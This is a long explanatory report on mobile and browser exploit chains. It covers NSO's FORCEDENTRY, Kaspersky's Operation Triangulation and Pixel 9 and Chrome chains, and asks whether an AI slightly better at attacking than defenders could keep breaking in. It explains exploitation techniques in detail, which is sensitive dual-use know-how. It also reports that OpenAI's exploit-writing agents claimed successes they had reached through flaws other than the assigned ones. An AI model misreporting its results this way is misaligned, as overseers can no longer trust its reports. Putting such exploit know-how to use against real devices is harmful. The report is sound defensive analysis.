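# Exploit chains against iPhones, Android phones and Chrome, and what their persistence says about a leading AI's advantage over defenders

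## What an exploit chain has to defeat

An exploit chain is a series of attacks on one device's software, in which each attack gives the access that the next one needs. Attackers use chains because the makers of phones and browsers have split their products into compartments, so breaking into one seldom opens the rest. Since 2021, spyware companies and state teams have repeatedly broken into iPhones, Android phones and Google's Chrome browser, even though Apple and Google are two of the richest companies in the world and test these products continuously. That history is also evidence about how much an AI system could break if it were only slightly better at attacking software than the systems that defend it.

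A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do things its developers never intended. An exploit is the crafted input or small program that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-day attacks in 2025, uses this definition for its count. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already patched but that attackers can still exploit on devices without the update.

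### From a message to full control

To attack a phone remotely, an attacker first has to get a program on it to process a file or web page they created. In a one-click attack, the victim taps a link or visits a page, and the browser loads the attacker's content. A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, because phones process a good deal of incoming material before anyone looks at it. *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 Part 3*, from Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, describes a clear case. The Google Messages app transcribes incoming audio messages before the user interacts with them, so anyone able to send such a message could reach the phone's decoder for Dolby audio. This convenience feature had enlarged the attack surface, which is all the code that an attacker's input can reach. Owners cannot protect themselves from a zero-click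 attack by being careful, which partly explains why Apple offers researchers twice as much for a zero-click chain as for a one-click chain.

The receiving program is usually a parser, code that reads a file format and turns it into a picture, a sound or a page. Programmers wrote most of the parsers in phones and browsers in C and C++, which require them to manage memory themselves. If they make a mistake, an attacker may be able to craft input that makes the program read or write memory it should not, which is called memory corruption. For example, a file might contain an image larger than its stated size, so that the extra data overwrites whatever the program had stored next to it in memory. If that data overwrites the address of the next piece of code to run, the attacker can redirect the program. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the zero-days of 2025, across all kinds of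 products and not just phones, to memory-safety flaws.

The attacker now faces the first mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so the attacker does not know which address to send the program to. Attackers usually get around this with a second flaw that leaks an address, so a single stage of a chain can require two flaws. With pointer authentication, according to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the processor signs code addresses with secret keys, stores each signature in the unused bits at the top of the 64-bit pointer, and checks it before use. If an attacker has replaced the address, the check fails and the program aborts.

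Memory tagging catches the attack earlier. Each block of memory a program requests gets a secret tag, and the hardware allows access only with the matching tag, so the oversized image should crash the program as soon as it overflows its block. The chip designer Arm published the specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple has since used it to build a defence called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which combines hardware tags with hardened memory allocators on devices with A19, M5 and later chips.

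Signed pointers and tags don't help when a program correctly follows faulty rules. In 2026, researchers at Bynario, a small security firm, found a flaw in macOS's Screen Sharing feature that let them run commands with full privileges. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that, by their account, they corrupted no memory, so MIE doesn't protect against the technique.

An attacker who can run code inside the parser still has limited access, because the parser normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain the damage. Chrome, for example, draws web pages in a renderer process that cannot open the user's files and has to send requests to a more privileged process instead. To get out, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the code that handles those requests or in a part of the operating system that the restricted process can still reach. Vendors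 respond by reducing what it can reach. Apple reports that the page-rendering process of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, can no longer directly access thousands of communication endpoints elsewhere in the system, or one whole category of driver interface. Apple also pays less for an exploit that takes over only this process, on the grounds that modern renderers are "exceptionally complex". This suggests that Apple expects to keep finding flaws in the renderer and relies on the sandbox to contain them.

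Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, confines corrupted memory to a cage within the renderer. A chain built in August 2026 by XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, had to escape both this cage and the renderer's sandbox. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) identifies one flaw each in V8's compiler, the decoder for animated WebP images, and Chrome's crash reporter, Crashpad. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, the compiler flaw gave control of memory inside the cage, the image flaw led out of the cage, and the Crashpad flaw led out of the sandbox. The chain let a web page launch the Calculator on a Windows computer, but did not extend to the kernel.

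On a phone, the attacker usually wants control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory, runs the hardware and keeps apps apart. Someone who can read and write the kernel's memory can lift the restrictions on their own process and read what other apps have stored. Kernels have their own address randomisation and, on some newer devices, memory tagging. Apple has added protections meant to work even after an attacker compromises the kernel. After start-up, the memory controller blocks all writes to the region that holds kernel code. A separate monitor with more privilege than the kernel guards the page tables (the records of which memory each program may use, and for what), even against an attacker who can write to the rest of kernel memory.

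Depending on the device, an attacker may not have to defeat all of these defences. Project Zero (2026) needed only two exploits to get from a zero-click starting point to root, the highest level of privilege, on Google's own Pixel 9. One attacked the Dolby decoder, and the other attacked BigWave, a hardware driver that runs in the kernel. The decoder's restricted process could reach that driver, so the researchers did not need a separate sandbox escape. A summary of the team's findings on daily.dev mentions ineffective kernel address randomisation on Pixel phones and missing filters on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel.

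The attacker still has to install the spyware, the program that copies messages, tracks the phone's location or switches on the microphone. iPhones run only signed code, and the monitor that guards the page tables helps enforce this rule, so control of the kernel is not enough by itself. Keeping the spyware on the phone is harder still. Phones verify their system software each time they start, and a restart clears anything that exists only in memory. An attacker without persistence, the ability to survive a restart, has to break in again. Google's top reward for a chain against a Pixel is twice as high with persistence as without it.

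### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A researcher who makes a decoder crash has found a flaw, but often knows little more than that the program wrote something in the wrong place. To exploit the flaw, the researcher has to control what the program writes and where, get past the mitigations, and make the exploit work on someone else's phone on the first attempt, because a crash may leave traces that reveal the attack.

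Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before large language models, a team of four needed six to nine months to do both kinds of work for a full Chrome chain. This is XBOW's own estimate, and the company has an interest in a high one. XBOW's first submission took two months, and the August chain took six days. Playtech reports that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the code and built early versions of the exploits, at a cost of about $40,000, while people chose the targets, checked the conclusions and decided which flaws to combine.

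OpenAI has published figures for the separate steps, but only for one link of a chain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the Linux kernel on machines with a standard desktop system. A first group of agents narrowed the search to about 7% of the code, the security-relevant part that users with few privileges can reach. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and a third triggered 1,724 of them. Other agents worked on the most promising bugs and wrote 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user root access. The exploits relied on 948 distinct flaws and cost an average of $1,279 per flaw.

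If those figures hold, this model can now routinely turn a reproducible kernel bug into an exploit. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the agents' reports needed checking. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed successes had reached root through a flaw other than the assigned one. The result also applies only partly to phones. Each of these exploits starts with code already running on the machine, so it could serve only as a late stage of a chain, and a sandboxed process on Android can reach less of the kernel than a desktop user can. Google makes a similar distinction in its reward rules, which now give low priority to reports of Linux kernel flaws unless the researcher proves that the flaw is exploitable on Android or on a Google device.

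### What the defenders do

By volume, most of the searching is fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for faults. Google fuzzes Chrome with a system called ClusterFuzz, and since 2016 it has offered the same system free to open-source projects under the name OSS-Fuzz. Syzkaller fuzzes kernels by generating sequences of system calls and checking whether the kernel fails. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, a summary of the project's documentation, lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

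Fuzzing is still useful alongside AI scanning. A fuzzer reports a fault only after it has made the program fail, so false alarms are rare. Kilian and Ingram note that AI scanners often produce many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Since July 2026, Google has combined fuzzing with AI. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, an AI agent called CodeMender can write the patch. For now, Google's engineers review the patches before they go out.

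But fuzzing tests only the code its inputs reach. In December 2024 a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes this to low coverage, citing public statistics that showed GStreamer had two active fuzzers covering around 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Years of fuzzing are therefore little evidence that a program has been thoroughly tested unless its coverage is also known.

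Both companies also employ people to attack their own products. Apple's Security Engineering and Architecture team studies how real chains move from one compartment to the next so that it can change the design of the defences. Project Zero does comparable work at Google and publishes it. In its Pixel 9 project, it found the flaws within days and had working exploits within weeks, according to the account on daily.dev, but some patches took 139 days or more. The Dolby flaw was present across all of Android until January 2026. For months, the defenders knew about the flaw while users remained exposed to anyone else who had found it.

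Google and Apple also pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Google paid more than 700 researchers in 2025, a record year according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the total at $17.1 million, including over $3.7 million for Chrome. Apple has paid over $35 million since it opened its programme to the public in 2020. It raised its top rewards in November 2025, and Google followed for Android in spring 2026. The current Google figures below come from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026), and the earlier ones from HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million*.

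| Attack that the researcher demonstrates | Earlier top reward | Top reward in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million |
| iPhone, one-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Pixel, zero-click chain against the Titan M2 security chip, with persistence | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same Pixel chain without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |

Apple lists the $2 million award, which bonuses can raise above $5 million, for attacks that reach the kernel. A zero-click attack that stops in user space, where ordinary programs run, earns at most $350,000. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain against Chrome, and XBOW received that amount.

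AI has disrupted this arrangement. Google lowered its Chrome rewards in spring 2026 in response to a surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, and shifted its Android programme towards flaws that AI tools find difficult. By October it had partly reversed the cuts and quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws in Chrome, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Apple, facing a flood of machine-written claims, capped the number of reports each researcher may have open. According to Sims, the seven people at Bynario had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before, and in 2026 they found more than 50 in three weeks with the help of ChatGPT. When they tried to submit five of them, the cap at first blocked them. Verifying a report still takes far more human time than producing one, so when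 researchers find many more flaws, vendors do not immediately fix many more.

Another approach is to switch off code that an attacker might reach. Apple's Lockdown Mode, a setting for people with reason to fear spyware, blocks most types of message attachment and disables some web features, including the just-in-time compilation that speeds up JavaScript. Advanced Protection, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, restricts JavaScript optimisation in Chrome, blocks apps from unknown sources and turns on memory tagging for supported apps where the hardware allows it. Switching off code protects even against flaws in it that nobody has found yet. Both settings make the phone less convenient to use, so the companies leave them off by default.

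### Who builds the chains

Much of the work of exploiting phones comes from commercial surveillance vendors, which sell governments spyware and the exploits that install it. The Record describes the product as a bundle of an exploit chain for the chosen device, the spyware and the servers that collect the data, so the customer needs little skill of its own. Google was tracking about 40 such vendors in February 2024, when it published *Buying Spying*, which lists journalists, human rights defenders, dissidents and opposition politicians among the targets. Apple said in October 2025 that the only system-level attacks on iPhones it had observed in the wild came from such spyware, and that the exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop and were used against very few people.

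Exploit brokers buy exploits from the researchers who find flaws, then resell the exploits, often to governments or to vendors that supply governments. The Stack interprets Apple's higher bounties as an attempt to get researchers of uncertain loyalty to sell to Apple instead of to brokers.

State teams build or acquire exploits for their own espionage. Charrier and colleagues found that China-linked groups remained the most active of these in 2025, but concentrated on network equipment and security appliances, where defenders have poor visibility. The commercial vendors kept to phones and browsers. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days that year to the vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Criminal groups also used zero-days, mostly against business software. These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and attributed, and Charrier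 and colleagues warn that attackers have become better at hiding.

All of these vendors have far fewer staff and far less money than Apple or Google. They need only one workable flaw for each barrier on a single route, while the defenders have to watch every route, but a patch at any link can put the whole chain out of use. If a small group can keep beating large defenders, might a slightly stronger AI keep beating many weaker ones, even after they had all scanned the same software and its makers had fixed what they found? A capability margin is how much better one party is at finding and exploiting flaws than the parties defending against it, and residual flaws are the exploitable flaws left after defenders have searched and patched. Whether a small margin would be enough depends on why the human attackers got through. If they found flaws that the defenders lacked the skill to see, a small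 margin could be a large advantage. If they got in through code that nobody had searched properly, or through flaws that the software's maker knew about and had not yet patched, then enough weaker AIs might close the same gaps, provided that somebody ships the fixes.

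## FORCEDENTRY (2021): an iMessage attack that went around Apple's new sandbox

In December 2020 the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage against civil society, reported that someone had hacked journalists' iPhones through iMessage without the victims clicking anything. It suspected NSO Group, the Israeli vendor of the Pegasus spyware, and believed that the exploit did not work on iOS 14. In that version Apple had rebuilt how it handled incoming messages and moved most of the parsing into a new sandboxed process called BlastDoor. By February 2021 NSO's customers had another zero-click attack on iMessage. In *FORCEDENTRY*, the Citizen Lab's report on this attack, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) suspect that NSO developed it in response to BlastDoor. The attack got in through a part of the message system that Apple had left outside BlastDoor.

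### What BlastDoor was meant to stop

Groß (2021), a researcher at Project Zero, spent about a week reverse-engineering the new system. He examined each step of a typical zero-click attack, from finding a flaw that a message can reach silently to escaping the sandbox, and concluded that Apple had made every step harder.

Before iOS 14, a process called imagent parsed messages itself. In iOS 14, it passes the raw message almost immediately to BlastDoor, which unpacks it, checks the type of each field and returns a structured result. Apple wrote most of BlastDoor's own code in Swift, a language that largely prevents memory corruption, but BlastDoor still calls older C and Objective-C code for some formats. BlastDoor's sandbox blocks access to the network, hardware drivers and nearly all files, and lets it contact only a few other processes.

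Two more changes targeted attacks that rely on repeated attempts. iPhones used to load most system libraries at one random address, which was the same in every process until the phone restarted. An attacker could send a message that made imagent read a chosen address, then wait for the automatic delivery receipt. If no receipt came, the process had crashed, so the address was empty. About 20 well-chosen messages were enough to locate the libraries. After such a crash, iOS 14 loads the libraries at a new random address for the attacked process. It also doubles the wait before each further restart of the process, up to 20 minutes, so an attack that once took minutes would take hours. Groß found this delay on only two services, imagent and BlastDoor.

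He judged the changes "probably very close to the best" that Apple could do while staying compatible with older software. But he couldn't tell which of them had stopped NSO's earlier exploit, and he acknowledged that the exploit might only need some re-engineering to work again.

### A PDF labelled as a GIF

The Citizen Lab captured the new exploit and shared a copy with Project Zero. In December 2021, Beer and Groß used it to publish the first explanation of how a zero-click iMessage exploit from real attacks works.

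The attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple ID username, and sent a file whose name ended in ".gif". Apple wanted GIFs in iMessage to loop endlessly, so before the message appeared, a process called IMTranscoderAgent made a copy of the picture with the loop setting changed. It did this outside BlastDoor. Judging by the function's name, its programmers probably meant it only to copy the file and edit one field, but it decoded the whole image and drew it again.

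ImageIO, the Apple library that did the decoding, ignores a file's name and works out the format from the contents. A file labelled as a GIF could therefore be in any of more than 20 formats, some of them obscure. Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send an iMessage.

NSO's file was a PDF that contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. Apple seems to have written most of its PDF reader itself, but it took the JBIG2 decoder from Xpdf, a PDF viewer whose source code is public.

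JBIG2 saves space by storing each letter shape once and having the decoder draw it wherever it occurs on the page. Before drawing a block of text, the decoder adds up how many shapes the block may use and reserves memory for a list of them. It kept this total in a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. If the shapes added up to 4,294,967,300, the decoder reserved room for only four. When it started filling in the full list, it ran past the end of the reserved memory. This is an integer overflow, one of the most familiar mistakes in C and C++.

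If nothing had stopped it, the decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed. The attackers arranged the memory so that the first stray writes damaged the decoder's index of the file, which made it stop copying after a few entries. Other stray writes replaced the recorded height of the page with a very large number. The decoder used that height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page, so it now accepted commands that read and changed memory outside the page.

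### A computer made of drawing commands

Up to this point the attack resembled a typical browser exploit. In a browser, though, the attacker can run JavaScript to calculate where things are in memory and adapt the attack to the device. A JBIG2 decoder runs no scripts and goes through the file only once, from start to finish.

NSO's developers got around this with another of the format's compression features. A scanned letter never matches the stored shape exactly, so JBIG2 lets a command correct the difference by combining two sets of pixels with the logical operators AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. In a black-and-white image each pixel is a single bit. Once the page had lost its limits, these commands could perform logic on bits elsewhere in memory. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and XOR with 1 flips a bit, so two operations make a NAND gate:

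NAND(a, b) = (a AND b) XOR 1

Any digital circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to define a small computer, including registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. They used it to search memory and do arithmetic while the phone decompressed one picture. Beer and Groß called the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen, and wrote that NSO's capabilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states".

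Because the exploit could search memory from inside the phone, it apparently didn't need the old exchange of crashes and delivery receipts, which iOS 14 had been designed to break. The attack still caused crashes, though. Marczak and colleagues found 27 copies of a second, much smaller file on the victim's phone, each of which had crashed IMTranscoderAgent, but they don't explain what these files were for. If Apple still applied the restart delay only to the two services Groß had identified, the delay would not have slowed these crashes.

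### Out of the sandbox without corrupting memory

IMTranscoderAgent ran in its own sandbox, which the attackers still had to escape. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the computer inside the image was used only to make the process load and run a query hidden in the image data. It did this by forging a software object. Until iOS 14.5, pointer authentication did not protect the field that identifies an object's type. Groß had noticed in January 2021 that Apple was already adding signatures to this field but not yet checking them.

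Apple's developers normally use such queries to filter lists, for example to pick out the contacts in one city. Since 2007 the query language has also been able to call functions elsewhere in the program, so a query can do nearly anything a program can. NSO's query first deleted the temporary copy of the file that had delivered it, then sent a second query to CommCenter, a process that provides telephone services to the rest of the system.

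CommCenter accepted requests from the sandboxed process, and Apple had declared one of its functions so loosely that it took objects of any type, including queries. Apple had partly guarded against this by keeping any query that arrives from another process disabled until the receiving code enables it. CommCenter never enabled them, but the attackers found an obscure type of object, in a library of prototyping tools, that enabled and ran any query packed inside it.

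CommCenter had not loaded that library either, so the attackers first sent a speech-synthesis voice. To unpack the voice, CommCenter loaded an accessibility library that depended, through other libraries, on the prototyping tools. The second query then ran inside CommCenter, sent the phone's model and software build to a server, and downloaded and started an encrypted next stage. The analysts could not follow the chain further.

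This escape corrupted no memory, so pointer authentication and memory tagging have no effect on it, as with Bynario's macOS attack. It also did not depend on a particular version of the operating system. Beer and Groß could not say which parts of it relied on features and which on flaws. They expected attackers to turn to logic flaws like these as memory tagging became more common.

### How long it worked, and what Apple changed

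Marczak and colleagues believe the attack was in use from at least February 2021. In March they examined the phone of a Saudi activist, found Pegasus on it and obtained a backup. They noticed the files with GIF names among the message attachments only when they went through the backup again months later. The files matched two types of crash they had seen on another hacked phone. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and on 13 September Apple released iOS 14.8 with a patch, along with updates for Macs and Apple Watches, which had the same flaw.

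Apple needed six days to fix a flaw that attackers had used for about seven months. Its monitoring may not have covered the process under attack. Groß had observed that iOS 14 informs Apple's servers when a message crashes BlastDoor, which could reveal failed attacks, but an attack on a different process would presumably not trigger such a report. NSO's Pegasus deleted some traces of its activity from a database on the phone but left matching entries in place. The Citizen Lab had seen this mistake only with Pegasus and used it to attribute the attack to NSO.

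The patch corrected the arithmetic error, and later updates removed the route the attack had used. Apple moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15.0, released on 20 September. It may have planned the move before it knew of the attack, since the release came only 13 days after it received the files. For phones still on iOS 14, iOS 14.8.1 in October restricted the image formats that the exposed process would decode.

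The second stage was harder to close. iOS 15.1 removed much of what queries could do and blocked the trick with the prototyping tools. But in April 2023, Google and Amnesty International caught another chain being used to attack iPhones, and its sandbox escape again relied on a query of this kind (Beer, 2023). The security company Trellix followed up the FORCEDENTRY escape and found a new class of flaws. According to the abstract of the Black Hat talk *Apple's Predicament* (2023), researchers could completely circumvent Apple's new restrictions in iOS 16.

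### Rare skill or neglected code?

NSO may have succeeded because its developers were unusually good, or because Apple had left old code where strangers could reach it. The best evidence for skill comes from Stone (2022), *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Project Zero's survey of the 58 zero-days that defenders caught and disclosed that year. Most resembled flaws that were already public. Only two stood out as novel, and both were part of FORCEDENTRY. The JBIG2 attack stood out for its exploit, and the sandbox escape for its use of logic flaws. Stone called the JBIG2 exploit "an impressive work of art", but she did not think the flaw itself "especially notable". However, a sample of the exploit was publicly available for only 5 of the 58, so in most cases Stone could compare the flaws but not the exploits.

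The flaw's history points to neglect, since the JBIG2 decoder was still processing files from strangers twelve years after flaws in it were reported. In April 2009 the CERT Coordination Center's *Xpdf and poppler contain multiple vulnerabilities in the processing of JBIG2 data* (2009) warned of several flaws in Xpdf's decoder, including an integer overflow. CIRCL's *CVE-2009-0165* (2009) records an integer overflow in the same decoder that affected Mac OS X. Apple's own staff knew the decoder was fragile. Red Hat thanked two members of Apple's product security team for helping to report the 2009 JBIG2 flaws, in a notice reproduced in Vumetric's *CVE-2009-1179*.

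Apple had also had a more recent warning in April 2020, when Groß (2020) showed that messaging apps exposed ImageIO's decoders to zero-click attacks and listed about 25 formats, including PDF. He fuzzed the library for several weeks on a single Mac Mini, starting from around 700 sample images, and found six flaws. A separate two-week run on about 500 processor cores found eight more in OpenEXR, an open-source image library that ImageIO includes. Neither run found the JBIG2 flaw. Groß had meant only to test how robust the code was, and he expected other flaws to remain. He advised messaging apps to accept only a few formats. Apple limited the formats in the exposed process 18 months later, after NSO had used one of them.

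If Apple had followed that advice in iMessage before 2021, it would have blocked this way in without anyone having to find the flaw. The faulty code was public, so finding the flaw did not take secret knowledge. Debian's *CVE-2022-38171* identifies the flaw in Xpdf as the one that Apple patched. Xpdf's developers fixed it only in April 2022, and the developers of Poppler, a widely used library based on Xpdf, only in September 2022 (Manion, 2022, *JBIG2 integer overflow fixed in Xpdf 4.04, Poppler 22.09.0*). Even with Apple's patch as a clue, it took time to work out which open-source programs shared the flaw.

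Some evidence suggests that finding flaws of this quality is not especially rare. Google (2023) noted that in 2022 attackers were more often using the same flaws as each other, and that researchers were reporting flaws that attackers were later found to have. Some of those attackers may have bought the flaws from the same broker, which weakens the evidence for independent discovery.

Neglect explains how NSO got in more than skill does. An ordinary search of the decoder, by people or by a fairly weak AI, could plausibly have found the overflow. NSO's skill mattered because it made the overflow useful for an attack. Manion wrote, a year after Apple's patch, that the flaw readily crashes programs but that running code with it "is not straightforward". A defender with a long list of crashes might well have put this one near the bottom. A better attacker can benefit from that misjudgement even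 if it finds nothing that the defenders missed. Defenders can counter this by fixing memory corruption without waiting for proof that someone can exploit it, or by putting the code out of attackers' reach. NSO did not always need this much skill. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) found no second computer of this kind in NSO's 2023 attack on another image decoder through iMessage.

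The sandbox escape is better evidence for an advantage of skill. Each component did roughly what its programmers had intended, so a scanner that checked them one at a time might have found little wrong. The attackers had to see that a voice, a prototyping tool and a telephone service could be combined. Some of the groundwork was already public, though. A puzzle in a 2019 hacking contest had involved running code through these queries, and its author's write-up discussed the safeguard that keeps incoming queries disabled. The same year, another Project Zero researcher had pointed out that Apple's processes accept more types of object from each other than their declarations suggest. Beer and Groß doubted that anyone could review all the code that the sandbox left reachable. They recommended that Apple let processes exchange only a much narrower set of objects, so that people could check what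 remained.

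## Operation Triangulation (2019–2023): an iPhone chain that used an undocumented hardware feature

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, its name for a campaign against iPhones. The flaws behind FORCEDENTRY were all in software that Apple could read and test, but this campaign also relied on a feature of Apple's chips that no software on the phone seemed to use. Kaspersky's researchers recovered the exploit chain and described it publicly that December. They could not work out how the attackers had learned about the hardware feature.

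### How Kaspersky noticed

Kaspersky's own employees were among the victims. Securelist (2023), the company's research blog, reported in June that analysts monitoring the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices had noticed suspicious activity from several iPhones. Dark Reading's *2 More Apple Zero-Days Exploited in Ongoing iOS Spy Campaign* puts the number at several dozen. The analysts could not inspect the software running on the phones, so they made backups and used a public forensic tool to arrange the backups' timestamps into a timeline.

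The timelines of infected phones showed the same sequence. The process that downloads iMessage attachments ran, and an attachment folder changed although it contained no file. Shortly afterwards BackupAgent, an obsolete program that should not run in normal use, sent and received data. The attackers had deleted the message and its attachment but left these traces, much as NSO's Pegasus had left entries in a database. According to a later Securelist post, the analysts wrote a tool to look for the traces in other backups and then tried to intercept one of the messages.

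The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attacks were continuing when Kaspersky published its first report. The attackers' malformed message triggered no notification. Before installing the full spyware, they ran two programs that examined the device, which helped them avoid researchers' phones, according to OODA Loop. The spyware did not survive a restart, but the timelines suggest that the attackers reinfected phones. Some of their code stopped phones from installing iOS updates.

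The traces in the backups don't establish whether the same flaws worked for all four years, because they are mostly timestamps and records of data use, which don't identify an exploit. The version that Kaspersky captured supports Apple's A16 chip, which first appeared in phones in September 2022, so the developers must have kept updating their tools. As of June 2023, the newest version Kaspersky had seen the attackers break into was iOS 15.7. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) took the captured chain apart and found that it was meant to work up to iOS 16.2.

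### From a font to the kernel

The chain used four zero-days. The three researchers who presented the findings at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg called it "definitely the most sophisticated attack chain we have ever seen". Their team had by then reported more than thirty zero-days from real attacks.

The first flaw was in the code that draws fonts. The attackers sent a PDF through iMessage, as NSO had done, and the phone processed it without showing the user anything. TrueType fonts contain small programs that the phone runs to adjust the shapes of letters when it draws text. Apple's version of the font language had an extra, undocumented instruction called ADJUST, which had been there for more than 30 years according to *Researching Triangulation detecting CVE 2023 41990 with single byte signatures*. The flaw in this instruction let the attackers run code. Apple has since removed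 the instruction.

From there the attackers chained fragments of code already on the phone and ran several stages of queries, in the same query language that NSO's exploit had used to escape its sandbox. The queries altered the phone's JavaScript library to run an exploit of about 11,000 lines. This script used a debugging feature of the JavaScript engine to change memory and call system functions, and could bypass pointer authentication on newer phones.

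The second zero-day was an integer overflow in the memory-mapping system calls of XNU, the iOS kernel. It gave the script read and write access to all of the phone's physical memory. None of the four zero-days was a separate sandbox escape, so the attackers could apparently go straight from the first compromised process to the kernel, as in Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9.

### Registers that no software used

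On many other systems, this would have been enough for full control, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*. On recent iPhones, full control was still blocked by Apple's Page Protection Layer, a monitor that guards the page tables.

The third zero-day got around this protection. A processor controls other parts of a chip by reading and writing at special addresses, called hardware registers. The attackers wrote three things to a particular group of these registers: some data, the address where they wanted it, and a short check value calculated from the data. The hardware then put the data at that address despite the protection. The attackers used this mainly to edit the page tables.

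Larin looked for these registers in Apple's software. Each device has a file that lists the registers its system uses, but most of the ones in the exploit were missing from it. He found no reference to the registers in the files for other devices and versions, the source code that Apple publishes, the kernel and its extensions, the boot loader or the firmware of the chip's coprocessors. The M1 chip in Macs has the same feature, so he also monitored that range of addresses while macOS ran, and macOS never accessed it.

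He did work out that the registers belonged to the graphics coprocessor. Their addresses were close to the coprocessor's, the exploit began by turning on power to the graphics hardware, and the coprocessor crashed when he tried to access the registers himself.

A defender who had read every line of the operating system would therefore have learned nothing about what these registers did. Fuzzing the software wouldn't have helped either, since the system never used them. But part of the problem was visible in software. The kernel checks a list before it allows access to certain physical addresses, and it had apparently allowed access to these registers because nobody had listed them. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 16.6 by adding their addresses to the list, without changing any chips. Even without knowing what was at the addresses, a reviewer could have questioned the rule that allowed access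 to unlisted ones, though it would have been hard to show that the matter was urgent.

Once it had bypassed the page protection, the script could have installed the spyware. Instead it erased traces of the attack and invisibly opened Safari at a web page that checked whether the phone belonged to an intended victim. If it did, the page delivered an exploit for the fourth zero-day, a flaw in Safari. A second kernel exploit followed, using the same integer overflow and registers as the first.

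Larin and colleagues don't explain why the attackers broke into a phone they already controlled. The checks suggest that the attackers were willing to use an extra zero-day to keep their spyware away from researchers. They may also have added a new entry point to an older tool that attacked phones through Safari. The two kernel exploits shared almost no code except the parts that exploited these two flaws. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that different programmers wrote them. If so, flaws were probably scarcer than people who could exploit them.

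### How the attackers could have known

Some of the knowledge needed to build the exploit was public. The exploit paused the graphics coprocessor through debugging registers, and Larin recognised the routine because Apple's published source contains one that does the same for the main processor. The source has no matching routine to restart the processor, but he thought someone could easily work out how by experiment. He saw no similar explanation for how the attackers learned about the second group of registers, which did the writing.

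In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin, who publishes as marcan (2024), showed that the check value was an error-correcting code, extra bits that memory hardware stores to detect and repair damaged data. It came from a table of 256 numbers that Larin couldn't find in a large collection of other programs, and he had at first taken it for a secret formula meant to keep outsiders from using a debugging feature. Larin and colleagues concluded in an update that the feature writes directly to the chip's cache, the small, fast memory that holds copies of data in use.

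Such a code is easy to work out by trial. Each bit of the data has its own entry in the table, a number of 10 bits, and the hardware combines the entries of all the bits that are set to 1:

check = XOR of the entries for every data bit that equals 1

If only one bit of the data is 1, the correct check value is that bit's entry in the table, and there are 1,024 values to try. The table covers 256 bits, so recovering all of it takes at most 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 attempts. marcan assumed that an attempt takes 100 microseconds if a wrong guess does no harm and seven seconds if the machine has to restart. The whole table would then take at most about 26 seconds in the first case and about 21 days in the second. He concluded that the attackers didn't need an insider or a leak to get the table, and that they most likely obtained it this way.

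His demonstration was a simulation that covered only the table. It assumed that the attackers already knew where the registers were, how to arrange the data in them and how to tell whether a write had succeeded. Larin and colleagues accepted that the attackers could have discovered the feature by experiment, but pointed out that they would also have needed to suspect that it existed, find all its registers and learn the order in which to use them. A patient team could perhaps have done this by probing the addresses around the known debugging registers. Larin did the same in reverse, using the exploit as a guide.

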